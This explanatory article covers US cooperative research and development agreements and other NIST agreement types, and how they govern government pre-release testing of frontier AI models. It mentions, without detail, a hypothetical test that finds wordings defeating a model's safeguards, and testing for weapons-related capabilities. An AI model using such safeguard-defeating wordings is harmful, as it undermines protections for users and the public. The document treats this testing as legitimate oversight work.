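# Cooperative research and development agreements between US federal laboratories and companies, and what their rules mean for government testing of frontier AI

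## What a cooperative research and development agreement is

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract for joint research between a US federal laboratory and an outside party, usually a company. Each side contributes staff, equipment, know-how or materials. The outside party, known as the collaborator, may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the collaborator. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 to bring the work of federal laboratories into wider use, and agencies have since used them for subjects as varied as oral vaccines, roof shingles and the calibration of missile guidance systems.

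In 1987 scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, were almost ready to try gene therapy on human patients, using reconstructed material from an animal virus to replace missing or defective genes. They could make the cells in small quantities for research, but lacked the facilities and staff to make them in the volume and quality that clinical trials require. A private-sector scientist saw the opportunity and started a company, Genetic Therapy, Inc., that July, and it soon signed an early CRADA with NIH. *Technology Transfers* (1994), a set of ten case studies from the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, describes what each side contributed. NIH supplied the original idea, about six laboratory researchers, and its clinical centre with the attending physicians, and it paid for treating the patients. The company found venture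 capital and manufacturing facilities, employed about 30 researchers in its own laboratory and four more at NIH, completed two years' worth of laboratory testing and secured approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

A purchase would have suited this badly, because there was no finished product to buy and NIH's own scientists were doing part of the research. So would a grant: the company had raised its own money, and what it lacked was the underlying science, the physicians and the patients. (GAO chose its cases from successes that agency officials had put forward, so they are better evidence of how such an exchange works than of how often it pays off.)

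### The statutory definition

Federal law defines a cooperative research and development agreement in section 3710a(d) of Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code. The definition is one long sentence, and most of its clauses exclude something.

A CRADA needs at least one federal laboratory and at least one non-federal party, which can be a company, university, foundation, state or local government, or private person. Other federal agencies may join, but two agencies cannot make a CRADA on their own. There is no limit on the number of participants. One of the agreements that GAO studied brought the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into a consortium called PDES, Inc., in 1988, alongside six companies that wanted a common standard for exchanging product data. Some of the members were major competitors, and by 1994 the group had grown to 25 corporations and three government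 agencies.

"Laboratory" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers any facility that a federal agency owns, leases or otherwise uses, if a substantial purpose of the facility is research, development or engineering by federal employees. A parallel test covers government-owned sites managed by contractors, which include most Department of Energy laboratories. It also covers the department's nuclear weapons plants. Congress excluded the naval nuclear propulsion programme. The laboratory's director enters into the agreement under authority from the parent agency, which "may permit" its directors to do so. The director of a contractor-operated laboratory also needs an agency-approved document that sets the scope of the work.

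As for contributions, both sides may put in personnel, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property or "other resources". The two lists match item for item except that the collaborator's begins with funds and the government's does not. The government may give its share "with or without reimbursement", so a laboratory can charge the collaborator for all of its work, for some of it or for none. The definition sets no ratio between the shares, and GAO's cases vary a good deal:

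| Agreement | Laboratory's share | Collaborator's share |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and Optical ETC (1992), tiny heating elements on silicon chips for testing missile guidance | Five researchers; about $250,000 worth of laboratory equipment | Two to three years' worth of technical effort; $10,000 to $15,000; use of company equipment |
| Forest Service and an association of shingle mills (1988), fire-retardant treatment for wood | Development and testing worth about $75,000 a year | About $300,000 in cash over almost five years; milled wood for testing |
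| NIH and Bristol-Myers Squibb, the anticancer drug paclitaxel | Animal and clinical data; research expertise; paclitaxel and yew bark for continuing trials | Larger supplies of the drug; its own clinical trials; more than $300 million in spending by June 1994 |

The definition of a CRADA bars federal payments to collaborators with the words "but not funds to non-Federal parties". This limit was part of the design from the start. The House Committee on Science and Technology's report *Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1985* (1985) described the laboratories' contribution as personnel, services, facilities, equipment and other "non-monetary resources". The ban probably exists because other laws govern how an agency chooses whom to pay, often by competition, and how it accounts for the money. A laboratory director who could pay collaborators under a CRADA could bypass those laws. The Congressional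 Budget Office estimated that the bill would have no significant cost to the government. A collaborator must therefore finance its own part of the work, although help in kind can be worth a great deal, as it was to Genetic Therapy.

The last clause of the definition excludes procurement contracts and cooperative agreements. It takes the meaning of both terms from Title 31, where sections 6303 to 6305 sort federal agreements by their main purpose. An agency uses a procurement contract to acquire goods or services for the government's own benefit. It uses a grant to support someone else's work for a public purpose, and a cooperative agreement to do the same while taking a substantial part in the work. The clause cites the section on grants without naming grants, which looks like loose drafting, but a grant of money would fail the ban on funds anyway. Under the exclusion, an agency cannot escape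 the purchasing rules by labelling a purchase a CRADA, and a laboratory doing joint research does not have to run it as a purchase. The names are easy to confuse, but a "cooperative agreement" in the Title 31 sense usually gives the recipient federal money, while a cooperative research and development agreement never does.

Work that these exclusions don't rule out must still consist of "specified research or development efforts" that are consistent with the laboratory's mission. The parties have to name the work, so a general promise to keep in touch is not enough. Agencies must determine each laboratory's mission separately, so a project that suits one part of a department may fall outside the mission of another. The condition is somewhat flexible, and one Army CRADA covered a good deal that is hard to call research. The Army's construction engineering laboratories had written GRASS, a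 mapping program that many outsiders used, and the Army wanted to give up whatever part of that business did not serve its mission. It signed a CRADA with the non-profit Open GIS Foundation, which took over the newsletter, the annual users' conference and the sale of manuals, while the Army continued to supply software specifications and coding techniques.

### How Congress arrived at it

Congress created the CRADA by amending the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980. When it passed the original act, Congress found that many discoveries occur in universities and federal laboratories, but that putting them to use depends largely on business and labour. It also worried that American innovation was falling behind that of other industrial countries. The act required laboratories to take an active part in transferring their technology, and to set aside a share of their budgets and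 open an office for this work. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Federal Technology Transfer Legislation and Policy* (2018), a handbook from the laboratories' technology-transfer association, the act's primary concern was the spread of information.

Information was not enough, because many laboratories had no clear authority to work jointly with a company that approached them. The House Committee on Science and Technology found in 1985 that this authority varied widely among agencies. NASA had express authority in its founding statute and a long history of joint projects, while the Department of Agriculture, NIH and the Veterans Administration had little or no such authority. Laboratories elsewhere held back because approval took so much time and trouble. The committee gave the example of Peoria, Illinois, where the local economic development council wanted to draw on the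 expertise of an Agriculture Department research centre, together with the University of Illinois and local industry, to develop biological production systems. Vacant research buildings were available, but the project could not go forward without a change in the law.

The *Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986* made that change on 20 October 1986. It gave every agency the same power to let its government-operated laboratories sign CRADAs. To deal with the delays, it gave any agency head who keeps a veto 30 days to use it and required a written explanation of any veto. Its definition of a CRADA was almost word for word the present one, except that Congress added "intellectual property" to the two lists of contributions in 1992. According to AgResearch Magazine's *Partnering With Industry Pays Off*, an Agriculture Department poultry laboratory in East Lansing, Michigan, became the first government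 laboratory to sign a CRADA with a private company when it signed one with Embrex in 1987. They worked on a way to vaccinate chickens against Marek's disease before they hatch. By February 1989 the agencies that GAO contacted had signed 172 agreements under the act.

The 1986 act did not cover laboratories run by contractors, which made up most of the Department of Energy's research establishment. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 gave those laboratories essentially the same power, subject to agency approval, and gave the department's nuclear weapons laboratories a technology-transfer mission. Companies have good reason to hesitate before sharing secrets with any federal laboratory, because the public can request government files. The 1989 act therefore barred disclosure of confidential business information supplied by a collaborator, and let agencies withhold commercially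 sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. Congress has amended the section several times since, mainly to improve the collaborator's licensing rights and to allow longer secrecy in special cases. The most recent change, in December 2024, only added the governments of US territories to the list of eligible partners.

### NIST and its AI institute

NIST, the laboratory that joined the product-data group in 1988, is part of the Department of Commerce. It was founded in 1901 and was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. It works on measurement and technical standards. It keeps the official time with atomic clocks, and The National (2026) mentions its role in setting the country's data encryption standards. NIST is not a regulator and has no general power to license products, fine companies or delay a release, so it ordinarily needs a company's consent to examine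 anything the company has not made public.

NIST routinely uses CRADAs. Its policy, set out on the web page *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009, last updated September 2025), allows the work to take place at NIST, at the collaborator's laboratory or at both. The work must be compatible with NIST's mission and raise no conflict of interest for the agency or its researchers.

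Since 2023 NIST has also housed the government's institute for testing advanced AI, which has had three names. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), a press release of 1 November, announced that NIST would establish the U.S. AI Safety Institute, chiefly to evaluate the most advanced AI models and to develop standards for their safety, security and testing. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST, which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to rename AI "super intelligence", and by November the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dinner's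 *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) traced the order's effects at NASA through internal documents and recordings of meetings.

The institute is still not a regulator under its new name. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making "voluntary agreements" with AI developers and evaluators, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The term "voluntary agreement" fits a CRADA, but it fits other legal forms equally well. NIST does use the term CRADA in its list of institute news, for an agreement with the non-profit OpenMined.

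### Ownership, access and publication

Four legal terms recur in these agreements. A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The government grants it for a limited period in return for a public description of the invention. A licence is the owner's permission for someone else to use an invention or other property, and it may be exclusive to one user or open to several. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and the law protects it only while its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. One of its exemptions covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

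These rules conflict when a company and a public body do research together. A patent requires disclosure, so the company can't patent an invention and also keep it as a trade secret. Government scientists normally expect to publish, and their records must be released on request unless an exemption applies, but the company's investors may be counting on a lead over its rivals. In an ordinary purchase, the parties can often leave such matters to standard terms because one side makes the product and the other pays for it. In joint research, both sides do the work, and an invention may have inventors employed by each.

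Suppose that NIST staff and a developer's engineers test an AI model before its release and find a way of wording requests that defeats its safeguards. Together they write software that finds more such wordings automatically, which other developers could also use. The developer will want the weakness kept quiet at least until its engineers fix it. The NIST scientists may want to publish the method, and a journalist may file a FOIA request for the test results. If the work falls under a CRADA, the statute's rules on inventions and confidential information settle some of these matters in advance. The parties have to negotiate the rest in the agreement, before either knows what the tests will find.

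## Choosing the legal vehicle

A CRADA is one of about ten kinds of agreement that a federal laboratory can make with a company. Some cover a single exchange, such as a batch of samples or a confidential briefing, and others fund years of work. At NIST, the Technology Partnerships Office discusses a prospective partner's goals and then recommends an agreement, according to NIST's *Partnering Overview*. The choice matters because each kind of agreement has its own rules on money, inventions and secrecy, and the parties cannot always add terms that the underlying statute leaves out.

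NIST's authority to make research agreements comes mostly from two sections of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Section 3710a governs CRADAs. Section 272(b)(4), part of NIST's founding law, is much looser and allows NIST to make contracts, "cooperative research and development arrangements", grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions". Congress added other transactions in August 2022, along with the freedom to set whatever terms NIST thinks appropriate. Section 3710a leaves agencies' existing powers intact, so NIST may do joint research with a company without a CRADA, but the rules on inventions and secrecy that Congress wrote for CRADAs then don't apply.

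### How the vehicles compare

The main vehicles at NIST differ as follows (section numbers refer to Title 15 unless marked otherwise):

| Vehicle | Legal authority | Direction of money | Binding? | Inventions | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | § 272(b)(4) | Normally none | Normally no | No default | No secrecy rule of its own |
| Non-disclosure agreement | § 272(b)(4) | None | Yes | No default | Protects what one side supplies, not new findings |
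| Material transfer agreement | § 272(b)(4) | Normally none | Yes | As the agreement provides | As the agreement provides; NIST has proprietary and non-proprietary forms |
| Research collaboration agreement | § 272(b)(4) | None from the partner | Yes | No licence option; silent on rights in new inventions | May include non-disclosure terms; the parties exchange results |
| CRADA | § 3710a | Collaborator to laboratory only | Yes | Each side may own its employees' inventions; collaborator has a licence option | Statute protects supplied secrets; laboratory may withhold results for up to five years |
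| Guest researcher agreement | § 272(c)(7), on research associates | No subsistence from NIST for domestic guests | Yes | Guest or employer owns the guest's own inventions, subject to a government-use licence | Results go to the public |
| Facility-use agreement | § 272(c)(29) | User to laboratory, where there is a fee | Yes | As the agreement provides | Open to proprietary and non-proprietary work |
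| Paid testing or calibration | § 272(c)(2); § 275a on charges | Customer to laboratory | Yes | Seldom arise | As the terms of service provide |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | § 272(b)(4); 31 U.S.C. 6304–6305 | Agency to recipient | Yes | Recipient may usually keep title, subject to a government licence | Recipient usually publishes |
| Other transaction | § 272(b)(4), since 2022 | Usually agency to recipient | Yes | Negotiable | Negotiable |

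The MOU is the weakest of these. NIST's *Agreement Authorities*, a chart of the agency's agreement types, lists it as a "non-binding agreement" for fundamental research with a state agency or public university. NIST also signs MOUs with partners outside those categories. It signed one with the Department of Energy's Office of Science in August 2026 for joint work on AI, and Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, reported that the two agencies were still discussing further areas of collaboration. MOUs are typically used this way, to record an intention before the details are worked out. Slides from NIST (2026) also list frontier AI developers among the institute's MOU partners. A document's title therefore doesn't settle whether it is binding, which also depends on its wording and the authority of the official who signed it.

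A non-disclosure agreement is legally binding, and it applies to particular people. NIST's *Non-Disclosure Agreement for Receipt of Proprietary Information* (2016), a model form, has spaces for a description of the secret that does not reveal it and for the names of the NIST staff who will receive it. Those staff may not use the information in their own research or publications without the owner's consent, and may not pass it to a colleague in another division who does similar work. NIST warns its researchers that improper disclosure is a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. The agreement therefore protects the company but burdens the scientist, who may later have to show that a paper in the same field did not use the company's secret.

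Material transfer agreements serve a similar purpose for physical samples. Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory, describes them as "legal contracts" and requires one before it sends materials to an outside party. NIST has related forms for data and for software, and the software form covers only non-commercial use.

None of these transfer agreements provides for much joint work. NIST offers the research collaboration agreement for that purpose, as a lighter alternative to the CRADA. It can combine non-disclosure and material transfer terms with a simplified research plan, according to NIST's *Collaborative Agreements* (2023). The partner cannot contribute money and gets no option to license NIST's share of a joint invention, and the agreement does not cover who owns new intellectual property. These limits will probably matter to a company that hopes to sell the result, though they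 may not matter to two groups that want to compare measurements and write a paper.

Separate legal vehicles cover guest researchers, the use of facilities, and paid testing. Guest researchers come from companies, universities or other organisations to work alongside NIST staff for a few months to several years, according to NIST's *Collaborations*, a page from about 2012. A company that wants its visiting engineer's results kept private should choose a CRADA, which also allows the collaborator's staff to work on site. Under a facility-use agreement, the company does its own research with the laboratory's equipment. Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory under the Department of Energy, considers these agreements especially suitable for commercial firms' proprietary research. In paid testing or calibration, the laboratory does the work and the customer receives a measurement. The U.S. Code's *Chapter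 7—National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2010) has separate sections on NIST's service charges and cost recovery.

The line between a paid service and a CRADA is hard to draw when a company covers all the costs. The Department of Energy's 2016 order to its laboratories, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, required the company to contribute more than money, equipment or help in drafting the statement of work. A company could pay 100 per cent of the cost only if it also collaborated and the contractor running the laboratory told it about the other types of agreement. That was stricter than the statute, which lets a collaborator contribute money alone. The department issued a new version of the order in August 2026. According to *Technology Partnership Agreements*, published by NLR, one of the department's laboratories, NLR keeps CRADAs for projects on which it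 intends to collaborate and uses a different contract, an "agreement for commercializing technology", for companies that want specialised technical services.

In the last two rows of the table, the agency normally pays the other party. Grants and cooperative agreements come with a settled body of rules, including the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets small businesses and non-profits keep title to inventions they make with federal money. Other transactions have no such standard content, and agencies tend to define them by what they are not. One NIST funding notice described the planned award as "not a procurement contract, grant, lease", among other exclusions. The two sides can fit the terms on inventions or data to the project, but they have to write those terms themselves. Congress also required a yearly report on how NIST used the new power, as the statutory note reproduced by CustomsMobile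 shows.

### One set of terms for many members

Most of these vehicles suit two parties. When many organisations want to work on the same problem, NIST can use a consortium CRADA, in which every member signs the same terms. Separate negotiations would be slow, and members would also have to worry about each other's terms, with 19,900 possible pairs among 200 organisations.

The AI Safety Institute Consortium is the largest example in NIST's work on AI. NIST (2023) invited members on 2 November, the day after the institute was announced. It asked for expertise in fields such as AI measurement and system design; models, data or products; infrastructure to support projects; and space to host researchers and workshops. Each selected organisation had to sign the consortium CRADA, but the notice in the Federal Register (2023) allowed NIST to use a separate, non-CRADA agreement to admit bodies that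 could not legally enter into CRADAs.

More than 200 organisations had joined the consortium by its launch, each owing an annual fee of $1,000, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. Those fees would bring in little more than $200,000 a year, too little to pay for much research, and members contributed mainly in kind. By March 2026 NIST counted more than 290 organisations in the consortium, which it has since renamed and given a wider scope.

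Identical terms have to be acceptable to everyone, so they tend to be minimal. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which combines commercial products into model security systems, has an especially minimal template. The parties agree not to disclose any proprietary information to each other. They dedicate all inventions from the project to the public domain, and nobody seeks a patent or a copyright. NIST does not evaluate the members' products. The project produces a public guide that anyone can follow.

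The template also has each member decline its option on a licence. This avoids a practical problem with section 3710a, which requires a laboratory to ensure that a single collaborator can choose an exclusive licence, and to offer multiple collaborators rights that together amount to an exclusive licence. A laboratory could divide such a licence among three companies by field of use, but dividing it among 200 would be nearly impossible. A public guide would also lose much of its value if some of its readers' competitors owned the methods in it.

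In the AI consortium, NIST has the final say over the working groups. Otherwise, a few large companies could steer the agenda towards methods that favour their own products, or a dispute between members could stop a group from starting. Clause 4.6 of the consortium agreement leaves national-security testing of specific models to separate agreements. A developer can therefore join the consortium without submitting any model to such tests, and NIST can arrange the tests with one developer without involving the other members. This separation makes sense because membership is open to any organisation with something to contribute. A working group may include a developer's rivals, so members shouldn't use it to discuss how to get instructions for a weapon out of an unreleased model.

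### Paying an outside organisation

NIST's agreement with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, works quite differently. On 22 December 2025 NIST announced that it was investing $20 million to set up two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025) said it would operate both with NIST experts, industry and universities, using its existing AI laboratory and security tools. The manufacturing centre's first project concerns drones, and Bennet reported a goal of increasing production capacity tenfold within two years.

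NIST pays a non-federal party under this arrangement, which the definition of a CRADA forbids. In other respects it looks like a CRADA, since government scientists work alongside an outside organisation that brings facilities and know-how, and both sides describe it as a partnership. NIST's announcement refers to an "award" and an "agreement" without giving the legal form. A procurement contract, a cooperative agreement or an other transaction would each permit the payment.

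MITRE did its earlier work for NIST under a procurement contract. In 2014 it began operating a federally funded research and development centre, a research organisation that the government pays for and an outside body runs, to support the cybersecurity centre. The contract set general terms and let NIST order tasks as needed, and the first three tasks came to about $29 million. MITRE (2024) announced a renewal through 2029. This history makes a contract plausible for the AI centres too, but does not prove it, and NIST has had the power to use other transactions only since 2022.

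A single project can use both kinds of vehicle. The cybersecurity centre's consortium template provides for paid NIST contractors to work alongside the members. Members must give their inventions to the public, but a contractor may elect to keep title to its own under the Bayh-Dole Act, because its funding agreement with NIST, not the consortium's terms, governs its rights. A company that joins such a project should find out who else is taking part and what each participant has signed.

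### Three choices

The first case is a two-week test in which a developer gives NIST access to an unreleased model. Paid testing does not suit this case well. NIST's express power to test and calibrate concerns "standards and standard measuring apparatus", which is a poor description of a language model, and paid testing would make the developer the customer for a test meant to inform the government. An ordinary user account would not work either. Developers' standard terms commonly forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and many require disputes to go to the courts of a particular state, which NIST cannot accept.

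A non-disclosure agreement, with a software transfer agreement if the developer hands over any software, is the lightest arrangement that binds both sides. It protects what the developer tells NIST but does not clearly protect what NIST finds out for itself, so it is enough only if the developer can accept publication of the findings. If the developer needs time to repair a fault before it becomes public, a CRADA is the better choice, even for two weeks. Work under a CRADA must count as "specified research or development efforts". Trying out a new test method on the model should qualify, but running an established test and sending back the score looks more like a service.

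The choice is easier for a year of joint research on test methods. A CRADA fits because both sides contribute staff, the outcome is uncertain, and new software or inventions are likely, which is the situation Congress had in mind in 1986. The CRADA also covers the developer's confidential information, so the parties need no separate non-disclosure agreement. A research collaboration agreement would be quicker if the partners wanted only to exchange results and publish. But if their work produced a new testing program, that agreement would not settle who owns it, and the developer would have no option on NIST's share. Neither agreement would allow NIST to pay the developer's engineers. For that, NIST would need a cooperative agreement, a contract or an other transaction.

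A consortium CRADA is a good fit for guidance written with 200 organisations if the members will do research together, for example by running the same test on different systems and comparing the scores. NIST's institute has a CRADA with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a specific research programme that two parties can carry out by themselves. General guidance needs wider participation and less confidentiality, and may not need an agreement at all. When the institute wanted views on securing AI agents, it published a request for information and received about 400 submissions, according to NIST. It also put draft guidelines on automated evaluations out for public comment. Anyone could respond without signing an agreement or paying a fee. A consortium is worth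 setting up when NIST wants its members' labour, data or equipment as well as their opinions.

### When the vehicle does not fit

The most serious mismatch is using an MOU for work that produces sensitive results. The secrecy rule in section 3710a protects information from a "party participating in a cooperative research and development agreement", and a developer that has signed only an MOU is not such a party. FOIA's general exemption for confidential business information and the Trade Secrets Act still apply to the developer's own trade secrets. The findings are more exposed, because that exemption covers information that an agency obtains from someone else, and a government scientist's own measurements do not fit it easily. Congress closed this gap for CRADAs by letting the laboratory treat qualifying results for a time as though the collaborator had supplied them. That rule covers research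 "under this chapter", meaning the chapter that contains section 3710a, but NIST's MOUs rest on section 272, which is in another chapter.

If the journalist in the earlier example requests the results of a test that defeated a model's safeguards, the laboratory's director may be able to withhold them under a CRADA while the developer works on a repair. Under an MOU, NIST would have to find another FOIA exemption. It might succeed, particularly if the findings bore on national security, but a promise of confidentiality in the MOU would not be enough, because an agency cannot create an exemption by agreement. A non-binding MOU would also allow the developer to withdraw access as soon as the tests found something awkward, and NIST would have no contract to enforce.

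If a company builds a testing tool to NIST's specifications for free, hoping for a later sale, the arrangement may still be a purchase in substance, even if it is labelled as something else. Competitors who had no chance to bid would then have reason to object.

A CRADA also gives the collaborator an option on an exclusive licence, so one developer could end up controlling the commercial use of a test method that NIST staff invented and wanted the whole industry to adopt. The statute limits the licence to a field of use that the parties agree beforehand, and the government keeps a licence for itself, but neither provision helps a rival developer that wants to run the test on its own models. The cybersecurity centre avoids this problem by having its members decline the option when they sign, which would also work in an agreement with a single developer if the developer were willing.

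## Setting up, changing and ending an agreement

A CRADA at NIST starts with the scientists who would do the work. If they think a collaboration is worthwhile, NIST names a principal investigator, the scientist responsible for its side of the research. The investigator drafts a statement of work with the company and sends it to the laboratory's managers for approval. An officer in the technology-transfer office then negotiates the terms and circulates copies for signature. NIST described this procedure in 2008, and the office, now called the Technology Partnerships Office, still administers every CRADA. Because the scientists decide first, a company that approaches NIST through its lawyers probably won't get an agreement unless a NIST scientist wants to do the work.

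### The research plan and the signatures

The statement of work becomes the research plan in an appendix to the agreement. NIST's model text, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), requires the plan to give the objectives and divide the tasks between NIST, the company and both together, in enough detail for managers and lawyers to review. The plan must also explain how NIST benefits and how the project fits its mission. The appendix also lists each side's staff, facilities, equipment and other contributions.

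Under the main text, NIST may use the company's confidential information only for the purposes in this plan, and the company should disclose no more than the plan requires. Suppose a plan for testing an unreleased AI model covers only cyberattacks, and the testers notice that the model also gives dangerous advice about pathogens. NIST could not use the developer's confidential documents to follow this up without risking a breach of the agreement until the parties had amended the plan. A broader plan would avoid the delay, but the developer would have to trust NIST with more.

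Under the plan, each side promises "reasonable efforts" rather than a result. The time allotted to each phase is only a good-faith guideline, but the agreement as a whole has a firm end date. Either party can disclose the project's title, but outsiders may learn little else, because NIST treats the research plan, the company's staff list and the company's contributions as proprietary business information.

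The company also ticks boxes in the appendix to certify whether it is an American organisation, whether a foreign company or government controls it, whether other federal money supports related work, and whether the plan involves classified or otherwise restricted subjects. It must tell NIST within 30 days if relevant information in the appendix changes. Another box covers research on human subjects. This may matter for AI because researchers can test how much a model helps amateurs with laboratory work by giving volunteers the same task with and without the model. Such a study would probably count as human-subject research, and it could not begin until NIST had approved an ethics review or an exemption.

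The company's representative, NIST's chief counsel, the director of the NIST laboratory concerned and the director of the Technology Partnerships Office then sign, and no contract exists until all four have done so. A developer that signs first and grants access to its model before the others have signed is taking a risk, because the agreement's confidentiality terms are not yet in force. Applicants to the AI consortium have even less protection. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, NIST will not treat anything in a letter of interest as proprietary. A company that needs to reveal secrets during the negotiations should get a separate non-disclosure agreement first.

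### Checks on the laboratory's choice

Laboratory directors have wide freedom to choose collaborators, but the U.S. Code requires them to give "special consideration" to small firms and to consortia that include small firms. They must also give preference to businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially there. The statute sets no quota or scoring system for either duty and does not require a competition. When a foreign company or government controls the collaborator, the director must consider whether that country's government lets American organisations enter similar agreements.

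NIST adds its own requirement that the collaborator do its share of the joint research substantially in the United States. Congress and NIST probably wrote these rules with physical goods and laboratory work in mind, and the rules are awkward to apply to an AI model that a company trains in one country and runs in several others. The preference for American business does not exclude foreign organisations. In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST encourages them to apply and says it screens all applicants before inviting them to sign.

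A scientist who proposes a collaboration may have a private reason to want it, such as shares in the company or hopes of a job there. Agencies that use CRADAs must review their standards of conduct with such conflicts of interest in mind. The statute mentions present and former employees, and their partners, who negotiate licences or CRADAs with a federal agency. If an agency cannot resolve a conflict under existing law, it must propose a change in the law to Congress. NIST's policy prohibits such conflicts, and at NIH a deputy ethics counsellor assesses staff conflicts in CRADAs.

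Congress wanted government inventions to reach the market, and it allowed laboratories to let current and former employees help commercialise their own inventions, as far as the agency's standards of conduct permit. A ban on every financial tie would be simpler but would defeat part of the law's purpose, so agencies have to judge cases individually. In AI testing, the harder cases will probably concern jobs, because the government and the developers recruit from the same small group of specialists.

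The last statutory check is the agency head's power to veto an agreement or require changes within 30 days, which applies only if the agreement provides for it. NIST's template has no such provision. NIST's lawyers and technology office review the agreement before they sign, so the decision normally stays within NIST rather than going to the Department of Commerce. *Technology Transfer*, GAO's June 1993 testimony to Congress, found that officials at NIST and in the Army were already carrying out CRADAs with little oversight from headquarters and few financial or administrative requirements.

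### Approval at contractor-run laboratories

The Department of Energy's laboratories have had a slower route. A contractor that operates a laboratory must submit the proposed agreement and a joint work statement, which describes the project's purpose and scope and assigns each party's responsibilities. The department has 30 days to approve them, reject them or request specific changes, and the laboratory may not sign until the department has approved both. The extra control makes some sense, since the laboratory's director works for a contractor and would be committing the government's staff time and equipment to another company.

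In testimony in 1993, GAO criticised the department's tightly controlled, centralised process for keeping the laboratories from realising their full potential. Members of Congress had already asked GAO why some other federal laboratories had signed more agreements than the department's, and *Opportunities to Improve DOE's CRADAs* (1994) compared the department with NIST and the Army. GAO found that central approval might have limited the number of agreements, and that the delays might have arisen because the law required separate reviews. But the process had also fostered many projects and reduced duplicate research. GAO lacked the information to decide whether central or local approval did more for American industry, so its comparison supports the view that local approval is quicker, but not that it is better.

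A company can wait longer than the 30-day limit suggests, because the limit begins only when the laboratory submits a finished proposal. By then the parties have already written the plan and negotiated the terms, and a request for changes can reopen negotiations. Congress has tried to shorten the process several times. In 2000 it let agencies approve an annual strategic plan instead of a separate work statement for each project, and in a defence act for 2013 it directed the department to streamline approval as far as practicable.

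The Department of Energy went further in its order of August 2026. Under a "master scope of work", a department official approves a general description of a type of project once. The laboratory can then decide that a new project fits the description, provided that it records the decision in writing and reports the agreements it has approved. Riskier projects still go to the department. A project that involves a partner from a "country of risk" and falls in a restricted field of technology needs an exemption from an under secretary. The previous order also allowed master scopes, but not for classified work, which the new order permits with specific approval from a federal security official.

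It is hard to predict whether laboratories will use the new freedom carefully, but their past record on approvals is reasonably good. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2018) found that CRADAs had generally been awarded, funded and approved according to the department's rules. Auditors have found more problems at the end of agreements. The department requires a final technical report when a CRADA finishes or the parties terminate it, but audits in 2009 and 2013 found that laboratories did not always obtain these reports or pass them on. An agency can easily delay signing an agreement until the paperwork is complete, but it has less leverage over researchers who have finished a project and moved on to another.

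### When the collaborator pays

A collaborator may pay for all or part of NIST's side of the work, as well as its own. The laboratory can keep the money and use it to hire people for the project, and these employees do not count against the agency's staffing limits. This is one of the most useful provisions in the statute for a government unit that is short of staff. It also means a developer could lawfully pay the salaries of the government employees who test its model.

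Some terms in the template limit what the company gets for its money. NIST supervises the project administratively and scientifically, and each party keeps sole control of its own personnel. Equipment that NIST buys with the company's money belongs to NIST. The company may not use NIST's name in advertising for a related product, or imply that the agreement is an endorsement. The rule against conflicts of interest applies to the agency as well as to individual scientists, so NIST could refuse a payment that would compromise a test.

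These safeguards protect NIST's formal control better than its independence. A team that relies on one company for half its salaries has a reason to avoid upsetting that company, whatever the terms of the contract. The public may not know about the payments, because they are among the contributions that NIST treats as proprietary. Readers of a favourable test result would want to know who paid for the test. The simplest remedy would be for the parties to agree in advance to publish the amount.

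The Department of Energy's August 2026 order drops the earlier requirement that a collaborator contribute more than money and instead repeats the statute's list of possible contributions. The department also lets a collaborator contribute money from another federal source if the terms of that funding allow it, so the contribution can be public money. On this point, NIST's template only requires the company to disclose related federal funding.

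The Department of Energy's laboratories have required collaborators to pay in advance, so that the government doesn't have to finance a company's share or chase an unpaid bill. This requirement can deter the firms that Congress wanted to help. In GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002), a study of why partnerships at these laboratories had declined, laboratory managers described it as a burden, especially for small firms. It would be a minor burden for a large AI developer.

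### Changing the terms and leaving

The NIST template makes changes fairly easy. A party that wants a change gives reasonable notice, both sides discuss it in good faith, and it takes effect when authorised representatives of both have signed a written amendment. If the parties intend to extend the agreement but have not finished the paperwork, the company and NIST's principal investigator can extend it once, for 90 days, by giving notice. The company needs NIST's consent to transfer the agreement, except to a successor that takes over a substantial part of the relevant business.

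Ending an agreement is easier still, because either party can terminate on 30 days' written notice without giving a reason. NIST can terminate immediately if control of the company passes to a foreign company or government. The template does not require a party that terminates to pay a fee, finish the work or compensate the other party for what it has already spent. For example, a company that has moved three engineers to Maryland for a two-year project has no claim for their relocation costs if NIST changes its priorities and terminates after six months.

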